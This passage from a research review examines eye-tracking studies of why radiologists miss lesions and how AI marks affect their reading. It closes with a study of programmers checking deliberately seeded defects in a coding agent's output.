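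With a 480 ms threshold, the usual sorting rule classes a miss after a 547 ms look as a decision error, which implies that the radiologist considered the gorilla and dismissed it. That seems unlikely. A few radiologists might have noticed a strange shape and taken it for a fault in the image, but they would probably have mentioned it when the experimenters asked everyone three increasingly specific questions about what they had noticed. A 1,000 ms threshold makes the same miss a recognition error, which is more plausible.

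Drew and his colleagues also tested 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed the gorilla. The four people who noticed it were all radiologists, which is weak evidence that expertise helps a little. If radiologists and novices were equally likely to notice the gorilla, all four would still be radiologists about one time in 20.

A much larger experiment without eye tracking found a similar miss rate. De Cassai and colleagues hid a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray, and 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported it. More of them may have noticed it, because the researchers asked only for comments on the case, whereas Drew and his colleagues asked more specific questions.

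### A breast tumour in a lung scan

*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists do better when the unexpected object, unlike a gorilla, matters to the patient. Fifty radiologists, about half of them trainees, searched a series of chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan, from a real patient, also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, which was visible on 17 of the 66 slices. Thirty-three radiologists (66 per cent) did not report the mass, and 15 (30 per cent) did not report the lymph nodes.

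| Average for each group | Reported the mass (17 radiologists) | Did not report it (33 radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the mass | 2.32 seconds | 0.52 seconds |
| Time spent on the scan | 145 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Share of the image searched | 49% | 44% |
| Lung nodules found | 60% | 58% |
| Years of experience | 12.8 | 12.1 |

Radiologists who missed the mass were about as experienced and as good at finding nodules as those who reported it, but they looked at the mass for much less time. Williams and her colleagues consider the evidence for this difference in viewing time too weak for a firm conclusion. Even if the difference is real, looking longer may have helped radiologists notice the mass, or those who noticed it may have kept looking.

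Many of the 33 probably hardly looked at the mass. If they divided their time evenly among the slices, it was on the screen for about 31 seconds, yet they looked at it for an average of only 0.52 seconds. It lay outside the chest wall, where nobody searching for lung nodules needs to look. The standard deviation of their looking times was 1.36 seconds, which with that average is possible only if at least one of the 33 looked at the mass for about four seconds without reporting it. But most of the misses may have been closer to search errors.

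To check that the mass was easy to see, Williams and her colleagues showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists online and asked them to choose the abnormalities from a list. Only one missed the breast mass, and three missed the lymph nodes. None reported either abnormality on a normal scan, so they weren't simply choosing everything on the list. The mass was therefore not too faint to see, an explanation that the mammogram study by Wolfe and colleagues could not rule out for its missed masses.

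Inattentional blindness may not explain every miss. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* limits the term to cases where the object is entirely unexpected, people can do their main task without noticing it, and the researchers ask directly whether they saw it. Here the scan had two unexpected abnormalities, and a radiologist who noticed the lymph nodes might then have looked for others. The questions came after the scan, so a radiologist could also have noticed the mass and forgotten it. However, two of the 17 who said the scan showed breast cancer had just denied noticing any other medically relevant finding. They may have said yes only because of the question, in which case the true miss rate was slightly higher.

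Another experiment by Williams's group suggests that directing radiologists' attention to one organ does not always make them miss more elsewhere. The researchers told radiologists that the patients in a set of abdominal scans were either liver donors or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but this evidently did little to help them recognise its abnormalities, as they did not find significantly more of them. On average, they found only 44 per cent of the abnormalities in the two organs.

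If inattentional blindness causes some of these misses, choosing more attentive radiologists may not prevent them. The review cites a meta-analysis of 74 samples in which standard tests of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object. The review suggests adding a check by someone with different expectations, because the object might be part of that person's task.

### Missing a second finding after the first

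Radiologists also miss lesions they have reason to look for, when they have already found another in the same image. In radiology this is known as "satisfaction of search", after a 1960s theory that a radiologist who finds one abnormality feels satisfied with the diagnosis and stops searching too early. Psychologists now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that such misses account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error.

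To measure how often one abnormality causes radiologists to miss another, researchers make two versions of an image. One has only its original abnormality, and the other also has an artificial lung nodule. If radiologists detect the original abnormality less often in the second version, the added nodule must be the reason, since nothing else has changed.

If radiologists missed a second abnormality because they had stopped searching, they should often have failed to look at it. Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of satisfaction of search*, recorded radiologists' eye movements as they read chest films. Adamo and colleagues report that the radiologists had fixated about 90 per cent of the targets they missed. Recognition errors were also 20 per cent more common on films with more than one abnormality.

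The experiment was less informative about early stopping. Radiologists had at most 30 seconds per film and ran out of time on more than 80 per cent of trials, so on most trials they had no chance to stop early. It is also unclear how many of the fixations came after the radiologist had found the nodule. A radiologist who looked at the original abnormality, passed over it and then found the nodule would count in the 90 per cent, although the nodule couldn't have affected that look.

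Other recordings are also evidence against the early-stopping theory. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), Berbaum and colleagues tested whether radiologists miss the original abnormality because they look at it for less time when there is also a nodule. Adamo and colleagues report that the radiologists looked at it for a similar time with and without the nodule. In 2001, Berbaum's group extended the work to patients with several injuries. When the first finding was a major fracture, the radiologists may have fixated all the second injuries they missed.

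Two other theories explain how someone could look at the second lesion and miss it. Finding the first may prepare a radiologist to see more of the same kind and miss a different kind. Or the first may use up attention and working memory needed to recognise the second. Psychologists have tested these ideas by having people search for Ts among shapes resembling Ls, sometimes with two Ts present. People were more likely to miss the second T if their eyes reached it 200 to 500 ms after they had fixated the first. They missed fewer second Ts when the first disappeared as soon as they found it. Both results suggest that someone can look at a target while still occupied with the previous one.

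In the letter displays, however, people never fixated on about half of the second targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from radiology. Radiologists know where abnormalities are likely to be, while the Ts could be anywhere. A T is also easy to identify once someone looks at it, unlike many lesions.

Some of the early letter experiments exaggerated the effect because of how they calculated it. Suppose people find a faint T in 80 per cent of 1,000 displays and a dark T in 90 per cent, and finding one has no influence on finding the other. They will find both in 720 displays and only the dark T in 180. If they find the faint T second in half of the 720, they find the dark T first in 360 + 180 = 540 displays. They go on to find the faint T in 360 of these, or 67 per cent. This is lower than the 80 per cent for all displays only because the calculation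 leaves out the 360 displays in which people found the faint T first and then the dark one, not because finding the dark T did any harm. Becker and colleagues worked out a correction, which made the effect smaller but did not remove it. The radiology experiments avoid the problem by comparing all readings of the two versions, whichever abnormality the radiologist found first.

Adamo and colleagues also object to a single dwell-time threshold, since lesions differ in how long they take to recognise. The problem is particularly serious for satisfaction of search. If finding the first lesion leaves a radiologist with less attention, she will need longer to recognise the second. A threshold that is right for images with one lesion would then be too short for images with two, and some of her recognition errors would count as decision errors.

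Berbaum and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of error without a dwell-time threshold. They had radiologists describe their search aloud while reading chest films, which let them tell whether a radiologist was consciously deciding about an abnormality. Fewer misses counted as decision errors by this measure than by dwell time, apparently because radiologists had looked at some abnormalities for a long time without consciously deciding about them. But speaking aloud also made radiologists miss fewer second findings, perhaps because they searched more deliberately, so their errors may not be typical of silent reading.

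### Longer looks at nodules that readers had not considered

Readers can describe only what they are aware of. In 2025, DiGirolamo and colleagues reported that radiologists' eyes react to some lung nodules that the radiologists neither report nor consciously consider. Six experienced radiologists and six people without medical training searched 18 chest CT scans, nine of them normal and nine with a total of 16 nodules. The radiologists missed an average of 59 per cent of the nodules, or about 57 of 96 chances to find one. The team measured how long people looked at each missed nodule and how large their pupils were, and compared both measurements with those for the same places on normal scans.

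In a 2016 talk about the work, covered by Radiology Business, DiGirolamo described how he identified the places that radiologists had considered. The radiologists left-clicked on nodules and right-clicked on anything else they had considered as a possible nodule, making about 60 right clicks per image on average. If a nodule had neither kind of click, the radiologist had supposedly not considered it.

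The averages and P values in the table are from the 2025 study. The 95 per cent intervals are calculated from them, assuming that each test compared one pair of averages per person.

| Measure | Missed nodules | Same places on normal scans | Difference (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, dwell time | 228 ms | 175 ms | 53 ms (24 to 82) | 0.005 |
| Untrained people, dwell time | 197 ms | 180 ms | 17 ms (−71 to 105) | 0.64 |
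| Radiologists, pupil area | 1,446 pixels | 1,349 pixels | 97 pixels (7 to 187) | 0.04 |
| Untrained people, pupil area | 1,426 pixels | 1,714 pixels | −288 pixels (−830 to 254) | 0.23 |

If the team is right that the eyes also stay longer on lesions the reader has never considered, a long dwell on a missed lesion is not enough to show that she made a judgement about it. That would weaken the case for calling such a miss a decision error.

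However, the extra time was only 53 ms, about a tenth of the usual 480 ms threshold. Radiologists looked at missed nodules on chest films for an average of three seconds, and this result doesn't show that unconscious processing could hold the eyes for that long. At 228 ms, the average miss in this study would count as a recognition error. DiGirolamo uses that term himself in *Eye-tracking to find missed Lung Nodules*, a project summary on the US National Cancer Institute's data-sharing site, where he calls the threshold for conscious recognition "arbitrary". The study is therefore stronger evidence that radiologists can have some detection of a nodule during a brief look than that they can look at one for a long time without making a decision about it.

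The sample is too small to support DiGirolamo and colleagues' conclusion that the effect comes from training. As with the two kinds of liver metastasis, the effect was significant in only one group, here the radiologists, and the interval for the untrained people easily includes the radiologists' 53 ms. The untrained people's pupil measurements varied so much that a difference three times as large as the radiologists' was not significant.

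Diagnostic Imaging's *Medical Students vs Radiologists in Lung Nodule Detection*, an earlier report of the work, describes a larger group of 12 radiologists and 12 first-year medical students. They also read nine normal and nine abnormal scans with 16 nodules, and again only the radiologists looked longer at nodules they had not consciously detected. This may not be an independent replication, because the 2025 study included data collected from 2014 onwards and some of the same people may be in both reports.

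Alternatively, the radiologists may have noticed the nodules and dismissed them. The right clicks make slow, deliberate rejections unlikely, since people who click on 60 doubtful places would probably click on a spot they had studied for several seconds. The clicks are weaker evidence against quick rejections. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists averaged 376 saccades, so if both figures are per scan, they made about six eye movements for every right click. A radiologist could glance at a nodule, take it for a blood vessel and move on without feeling that she had considered it. Her eyes might stay there slightly longer than on empty lung because it took a moment to rule out. This would be a kind of rejection, but a less considered one than the term "decision error" suggests.

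The comparison does not rule out this explanation, because a nodule is a small bright spot, while the same place on another person's scan may be empty lung. Comparing missed nodules with blood vessels of similar size and brightness would show whether radiologists look differently at nodules and at harmless things that resemble them. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* (2019) suggests that experts do respond to nodules automatically. A nodule in a briefly shown chest X-ray drew radiologists' attention to its side of the image, even though it was irrelevant to their task, but had no such effect on untrained people. However, when asked to find the nodules, radiologists detected them with 64 per cent accuracy, so they may have been aware of many of the nodules that drew their attention.

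The larger pupils could have other explanations too. DiGirolamo takes them as a sign of arousal, but Brunyé, Eddy and colleagues (2016), in *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation*, studied pupil size as a measure of how hard pathologists found a case. A radiologist's pupils might widen because a spot is hard to make out, even if the radiologist hasn't detected a nodule. Pupils can also take up to a second to respond, and the average look lasted less than a quarter of a second, so part of the difference may have arisen before the radiologist looked at the nodule.

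DiGirolamo also reported that radiologists' pupils widened when a scan contained a nodule they never looked at, which he attributes to unconscious detection. The widening could equally have come from finding another nodule on the same scan, since finding a nodule widens the pupils and they might have stayed wider while the radiologist read the rest. There were 16 nodules on nine scans, so a radiologist who missed one often had the chance to find another. Comparing missed nodules with healthy places on the same scan would help to rule out this explanation.

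DiGirolamo has proposed using these signals to prompt radiologists to look again, much as Kundel and his colleagues did in 1990 with circles around places where readers had lingered. *Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2023) reports that a machine-learning program located 78 per cent of missed nodules from the eye data alone. The abstract does not give the number of healthy places that the program also marked. Radiologists could quickly check a few such marks per scan, but if there were dozens, they would have to dismiss many harmless spots to find each nodule and could make the same mistakes again.

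## Radiologists reading with computer marks on the image

Detection software marks the places on a medical image that it rates as suspicious, usually with a box, circle or outline, and often with a score. The radiologist then decides whether a marked place needs action. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) point out in *Worse in real life* that radiologists use such software on the mammograms of millions of women each year, although several large studies found no benefit for detecting breast cancer.

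A mark can prevent a miss by drawing the reader's eyes to a lesion, or by leading her to treat a spot she has already seen as suspicious. Marks can also cause misses. A reader who moves from one mark to the next may never look at an unmarked lesion, or she may look at it and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. Accepting the software's output in place of one's own judgment is called automation bias, and it can lead a reader to report a marked healthy spot as well as to dismiss an unmarked lesion.

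Early experiments suggested that marks narrow the search. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found in 2012 that people with computer marks searched a smaller area than people without them, according to Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026). Klein and colleagues found that marks improved performance and shortened the search. These studies mostly used older software or people who were not radiologists.

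### Software that was nearly always right

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, recorded the eye movements of 12 Dutch breast radiologists reading 150 screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The AI software gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100 and used the highest score to place the examination in one of four risk categories. Radiologists saw the category as soon as they opened the case. They clicked a button to see the scores and the marks, which were diamonds for possible calcifications and circles for soft-tissue lesions. All 12 read the mammograms first without AI support and then, at least 52 days later, with it.

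| Average | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time looking at lesion regions | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until the first look at a lesion region | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

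With AI support, radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent about a second longer on the lesions, but they did not reach the lesions any sooner. The lack of a speed-up makes sense if they searched as usual before clicking the button to show the marks. They covered 7.5 per cent of the breast before the marks appeared and 4.7 per cent afterwards.

Missed cancers fell from 165 to 115 out of 900 readings. To classify the misses, the researchers extended the region around each lesion by 3 degrees and set the threshold between recognition and decision errors at 1,000 ms. The miss counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

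| Type of miss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search errors | 12.7% (about 21) | 8.7% (about 10) |
| Recognition errors | 30.1% (about 50) | 20.5% (about 24) |
| Decision errors | 57.2% (about 94) | 70.8% (about 81) |

With AI support, search and recognition errors fell by about half and decision errors by about a seventh, so decision errors made up a larger share of the misses. Gommers and colleagues think that AI support probably helped radiologists to find suspicious areas and to recognise that they needed follow-up. The counts fit this explanation, but none of the changes in the shares was statistically significant. As in the liver training study, some search errors may have become decision errors instead of detections.

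The software alone scored 0.99 on the ROC measure, higher than the radiologists did with its help. A radiologist who copied its scores without looking at the images would have scored better than the average reader, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence that the readers evaluated the marks. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial in which Wolfe says that the readers could apparently "have had more faith in this AI".

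The study also couldn't show whether radiologists miss more of the cancers that software leaves unmarked, because the software had found something suspicious in all 75 examinations with cancer and put none of them in the low-risk category. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that looking at less of the breast could be a risk when the software misses a cancer. With this set of images, it may have reduced the readers' accuracy very little.

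An intermediate risk score may have discouraged radiologists from recalling some women with cancer. Four of the cancers were in examinations that the software rated as intermediate risk. Radiologists recalled these women for further tests in 22 of 48 readings without AI support and 19 of 48 with it. One of the four had an ill-defined mass, and eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI support but only four with it. These numbers are too small to establish an effect. But the radiologists did respond to the risk categories, spending five seconds less on low-risk examinations and about ten seconds more on medium-high-risk ones. In the RSNA press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that a low score "likely reassured radiologists".

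### Three radiologists and boxes that were sometimes wrong

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) deliberately put errors into the display. Their 180 chest radiographs included 120 with a single nodule or mass. The team told three radiologists that the boxes on the images came from AI with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent, but had chosen the boxes itself to produce these figures. The lesion had no box on 24 films, of which 12 had no box at all and 12 had a false box elsewhere. The team also put false boxes on 12 healthy films, around structures that readers often mistake for lesions, such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows.

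Each radiologist read all the films with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The table gives the number of correct answers without boxes, then with boxes.

| Films | Total | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with a correct box | 96 | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Lesion, no box on the film | 12 | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Lesion without a box, false box elsewhere | 12 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
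| Healthy, false box | 12 | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| Healthy, no box | 48 | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The paper doesn't give separate results for the third row, because the row labeled as combining both kinds of error seems to pool the 12 films in the second row with the 12 in the fourth. The missing counts are calculated from each reader's sensitivity across all 120 lesions.

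All three radiologists found more of the correctly boxed lesions when the boxes were shown. But the second reader found only two of the 24 unmarked lesions with the boxes on, compared with 16 without them. This reader's count fell from eight to two on the 12 films with no box, and from eight to none on the 12 with a false box elsewhere. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because all 14 lesions whose result changed went from found to missed. The other two readers found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with the boxes on. The study therefore shows that boxes can make a radiologist miss unmarked lesions, but not how common this effect is.

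The second reader found 95 of the 120 lesions without boxes and 97 with them. With boxes, the reader found 16 more marked lesions but 14 fewer unmarked ones. Specificity rose from 63 to 82 per cent because the reader reported far fewer false alarms on healthy films without a box. A hospital that compared only overall sensitivity and specificity would conclude that the boxes had helped, and would not see that the reader missed more of the unmarked lesions.

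Matsumoto and colleagues also report an adoption rate, the share of films on which a reader's answer agreed with the display. It was 71 per cent for the first reader, 95 per cent for the second and 77 per cent for the third. A reader can agree with the display without relying on it. The second reader agreed with 95 of the 96 correct boxes but had found 79 of those lesions without any boxes. Agreement with wrong displays is better evidence of reliance. On the 12 films that had a lesion but no box, the second reader agreed with the display nine times. On the 12 healthy films with a false box, this reader reported the boxed spot eight times, while the other two readers each did so once.

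The researchers used only the films with a correct box for the gaze analysis. With the box, readers reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the film. Their gaze also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The paper gives only descriptive figures for the other groups of films, in an appendix, so it leaves open whether the second reader never looked at the unmarked lesions or looked at them but trusted the display.

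Readers searched more of the image with computer support in the study by Matsumoto and his colleagues, but less in the one by Gommers and colleagues. The order of the sessions may explain this difference better than the suggestion by Matsumoto and his colleagues that marks affect chest films and mammograms differently. The chest film readers had boxes in their first session, while the mammogram readers had AI support in their second. Both groups covered less of the image the second time they saw it, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly once they were used to the task or the images.

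Session order explains the other gaze results less well. In both studies, readers looked at lesions for longer with marks, whether the marks came in the first session or the second. The chest film readers also reached the lesion sooner with marks, even though they had the marks in their first session, when they had the least practice. Boxes that are visible from the start therefore probably draw readers' eyes.

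### When the software is wrong about a mammogram

Gommers describes a newer experiment in her thesis. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, under three conditions in random order, which avoids the problem of session order. They had no AI support, saw the risk category immediately and the marks on request, or saw everything immediately. Gommers and her colleagues deliberately included 48 examinations that the software had got wrong, either by giving a cancer a score below 43, too low for a mark, or by giving a healthy examination a score of 43 or more.

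| Area under the ROC curve | No AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right (102 examinations) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Software wrong (48 examinations) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| All 150 examinations | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

A score below 0.5 means that the radiologists tended to rate the healthy mammograms as more suspicious than the ones with cancer. They did this on the second group even without AI support, because the researchers had selected cancers that the software rated as harmless and healthy breasts that it rated as suspicious, and these evidently misled the radiologists too. AI support made the ratings on these examinations significantly worse. Radiologists recalled 27 per cent of the cancers in this group without AI support, 20 per cent with marks on request and 12 per cent with marks at once, but these differences were not statistically significant.

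Delaying the marks did not protect the radiologists' judgement from the software's influence. Gommers and her team had hoped that a button would let radiologists finish their own search before seeing the marks, and the 2025 gaze data suggest that it does. But radiologists in both AI conditions saw the risk category as soon as they opened the case, so they may have formed an opinion of the examination before looking at any part of it. The experiment had no condition that withheld the category.

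Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme as they read 60 mammograms, first without AI support and six weeks later with it. The software was wrong about 28 of them, missing 14 cancers and putting false marks on 14 healthy mammograms. On the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI support to 39 per cent with it. On the healthy mammograms with false marks, specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent, so readers recalled fewer of these women when the marks were present.

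Specificity rose, although it should have fallen if readers simply accepted the marks. It may have risen because readers took low scores as reassurance, since the software displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three false marks scoring 35, 35 and 10. Without AI support, six of the ten readers marked something for recall on it, but only two did with AI support. Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The ROC results in Gommers's experiment are better evidence of automation bias, because a general change in willingness to recall would not by itself lower them.

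The gaze differences in this study were tiny. On the cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI support and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one fixation every half minute. Average fixation length fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds in one group of cases, but the sources disagree about which group. The abstract by Taib and colleagues reports this result for the healthy mammograms with false marks, while AuntMinnie's article on the later journal paper reports it for the missed cancers. Both measures are averages over whole cases, so they don't show whether a reader looked at the cancer or the mark.

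Studies that measured only readers' decisions suggest that experience helps some readers resist wrong output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers, the least experienced gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the software had added a false mark. The most experienced gave it in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience gave less protection in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which the software suggested a category for the whole mammogram. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

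Warnings about computer cues help only partly. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three experiments in which people searched mammograms for a mass with computer cues. A mild warning did little. Explicitly telling people not to use the cues reduced misses and false alarms on images with a wrong cue, but when cancers were rarer, it reduced only false alarms. In all three experiments, people still made more errors when the cue was wrong.

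Radiologists do not always defer to software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers who knew the opinion of a first reader, either a person or AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader, at 81 per cent compared with 85 per cent with a person, because the software had lower specificity.

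### What a longer look at a marked lesion could mean

The extra second or so that readers spend on marked lesions has several possible explanations. Readers may be looking at the mark itself, which is bright and has a number to read. They may be examining the lesion once the mark has led them to it, or judging whether the software is right. As in the chest film studies, some of the extra time may also come from marking each reported lesion, which the radiologists in the 2025 mammogram study did more often with AI support.

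Comparing correct marks with false ones would help to separate these explanations, if the researchers also recorded gaze on the same places without marks. If the mark itself holds the gaze, a false mark should lengthen looks about as much as a correct one, but if the lesion holds it, correct marks should lengthen looks much more. Some false marks would have to be on ordinary tissue and others on structures that resemble lesions, because a convincing lookalike could hold the gaze as long as a real lesion.

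The researchers would need a reader's decisions as well as her gaze to tell whether she was evaluating the marks, because a reader who is judging them may look equally long at correct and false ones. A reader who evaluates the marks well should report more of the correctly marked lesions than she does without marks, but no more of the healthy places that have false marks. If she looks at both kinds for two seconds and reports both, the long looks have not helped her tell them apart, though she may still have tried to evaluate them.

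None of these studies has published that comparison. Gommers and colleagues measured looking time only on lesions, although the software had also given 28 of the healthy examinations a score of at least 40. Matsumoto and colleagues tested gaze only on films with correct boxes, and Taib and colleagues reported averages for whole cases. The nine-reader experiment in Gommers's thesis comes closest, because every radiologist read the same correct and incorrect cases with and without marks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. She and her colleagues plan to analyse those recordings next.

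## Programmers checking a coding agent's work

Computer marks show a radiologist where the software found something suspicious. A programmer who uses a coding agent, an AI program that writes and changes code on request, often has no such guide when deciding whether the agent's finished work is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people make this judgment and recorded their gaze as they worked.

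The team first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Some said they kept prompting an agent, approving its actions and asking it to fix problems, but checked only whether the end result worked. Several realised how little they had checked only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

The main experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers. Each did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each task, they had the agent write one function (a self-contained piece of code) to meet a written list of requirements. The agent put its code straight into the editor, and participants could then read it, change it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They had to run a set of hidden tests, and could submit the code only once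 it passed. They were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

In each round, the agent delivered correct code for one task. For another, its code broke one requirement but still passed the hidden tests (a silent defect). For the third, its code failed the tests, and a comment described the problem. The order varied between participants, who saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Smart glasses recorded their gaze and a first-person video.

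Participants could not hand over code with a visible failure until it passed the tests, so the silent defects are a better measure of how well people check. One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 such tasks with a known outcome. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of them (39 per cent) and handed over faulty code in the other 43. Six people resolved both of their silent defects, 16 resolved one and 14 resolved none.

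### What a test of the billing code had to contain

In one task, the agent had to write code that adds up what each gym member owes. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Entries in the test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
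|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the third test exposes the defect. The second tests a real requirement, but the faulty code passes it because it handles cancelled charges correctly. Running the example supplied with the task might not expose the defect either. To find it, a participant had to either include a refund in a test, work out the correct total and notice that the code gave a different one, or read the code and see that it never subtracted refunds.

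Nine of the 12 people who had this defect resolved it, the highest rate for any of the six tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading in the list, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
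| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first request in the list, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

The billing defect was probably the easiest to find because refunds are an obvious thing to test. The defect in the class times was a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been a "less than" sign. To expose it, a participant had to think of two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends. Only one person resolved it, yet average confidence on that task was about the same as on most of the others. The overall rate of 39 per cent averages six defects of very different difficulty, so another six could have produced a much higher or lower figure.

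### Where the 43 failures began

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 tasks progressed from checking to repair. They used the participants' messages to the agent, the examples the participants ran and the logs of the participants' other actions.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Unresolved tasks that got no further |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the required tests | 71 | 6 |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 |
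| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 | 5 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 |
| Resolved it by this route | 26 | – |

Participants resolved the two remaining defects without a targeted check. The paper gives two accounts of how they did this. In the first, both participants found the problem by reading and editing the code. In the second, only one participant did so, and a general check was enough for the other participant.

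Nearly everyone did something beyond the required tests, so recording only whether people had checked would have been little help in predicting who would fail. What they checked mattered much more. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. Six of those 34 participants relied on the required tests alone, and 23 made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what for. The other five tested a real risk unrelated to the defect, as someone might by testing the billing code with a cancelled charge.

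In five further failures, the participant had the evidence but did not understand it. Someone might run an example, get a wrong total and not realise it is wrong. This resembles a radiologist looking at a nodule without recognising it. In the last four failures, the participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it, which has no counterpart in the radiology studies.

The other 34 failures may not correspond to search errors, because the stages show what evidence participants produced by their actions but not what they saw. Participants could read the faulty code in the editor without leaving any trace in the logs. Someone who read the line that ignored refunds, thought it was right and then reran the supplied example would count as having done only a general check. In radiology, the same mistake would be a recognition or decision error.

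Classifying these actions also took some judgement. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first 75 per cent of the time. The number of tasks at each stage could shift by a few, but this is unlikely to change the finding that most failures happened before any evidence of the defect appeared.

### Feedback and warnings

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28 per cent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 per cent). They did extra checking about as often in both rounds (92 and 91 per cent), but they produced evidence of the defect in 15 tasks in the first round and 20 in the second. They were also better at recognising the defect from that evidence in the second round, failing to do so in one of the 20 tasks, compared with four of the 15 in the first.

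The feedback between the rounds may explain some of this. One participant had been sure that all three solutions were right but, after learning that one had failed, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice with the tasks and the editor could also have helped. Either way, the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than an agent that is usually right would.

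Dissanayake and colleagues suggest, on what they call preliminary evidence, that a visible failure also makes people more careful but that a single success is enough to undo this. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the benefit of a warning had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9 per cent. The 9 per cent comes from only six people, so it may reflect those people more than the effect of warnings. It may also be slightly wrong, because the paper gives an overall rate of 40 per cent for silent defects that came after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the resolved defects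 in the two groups add up to 13.

### Confidence in faulty code

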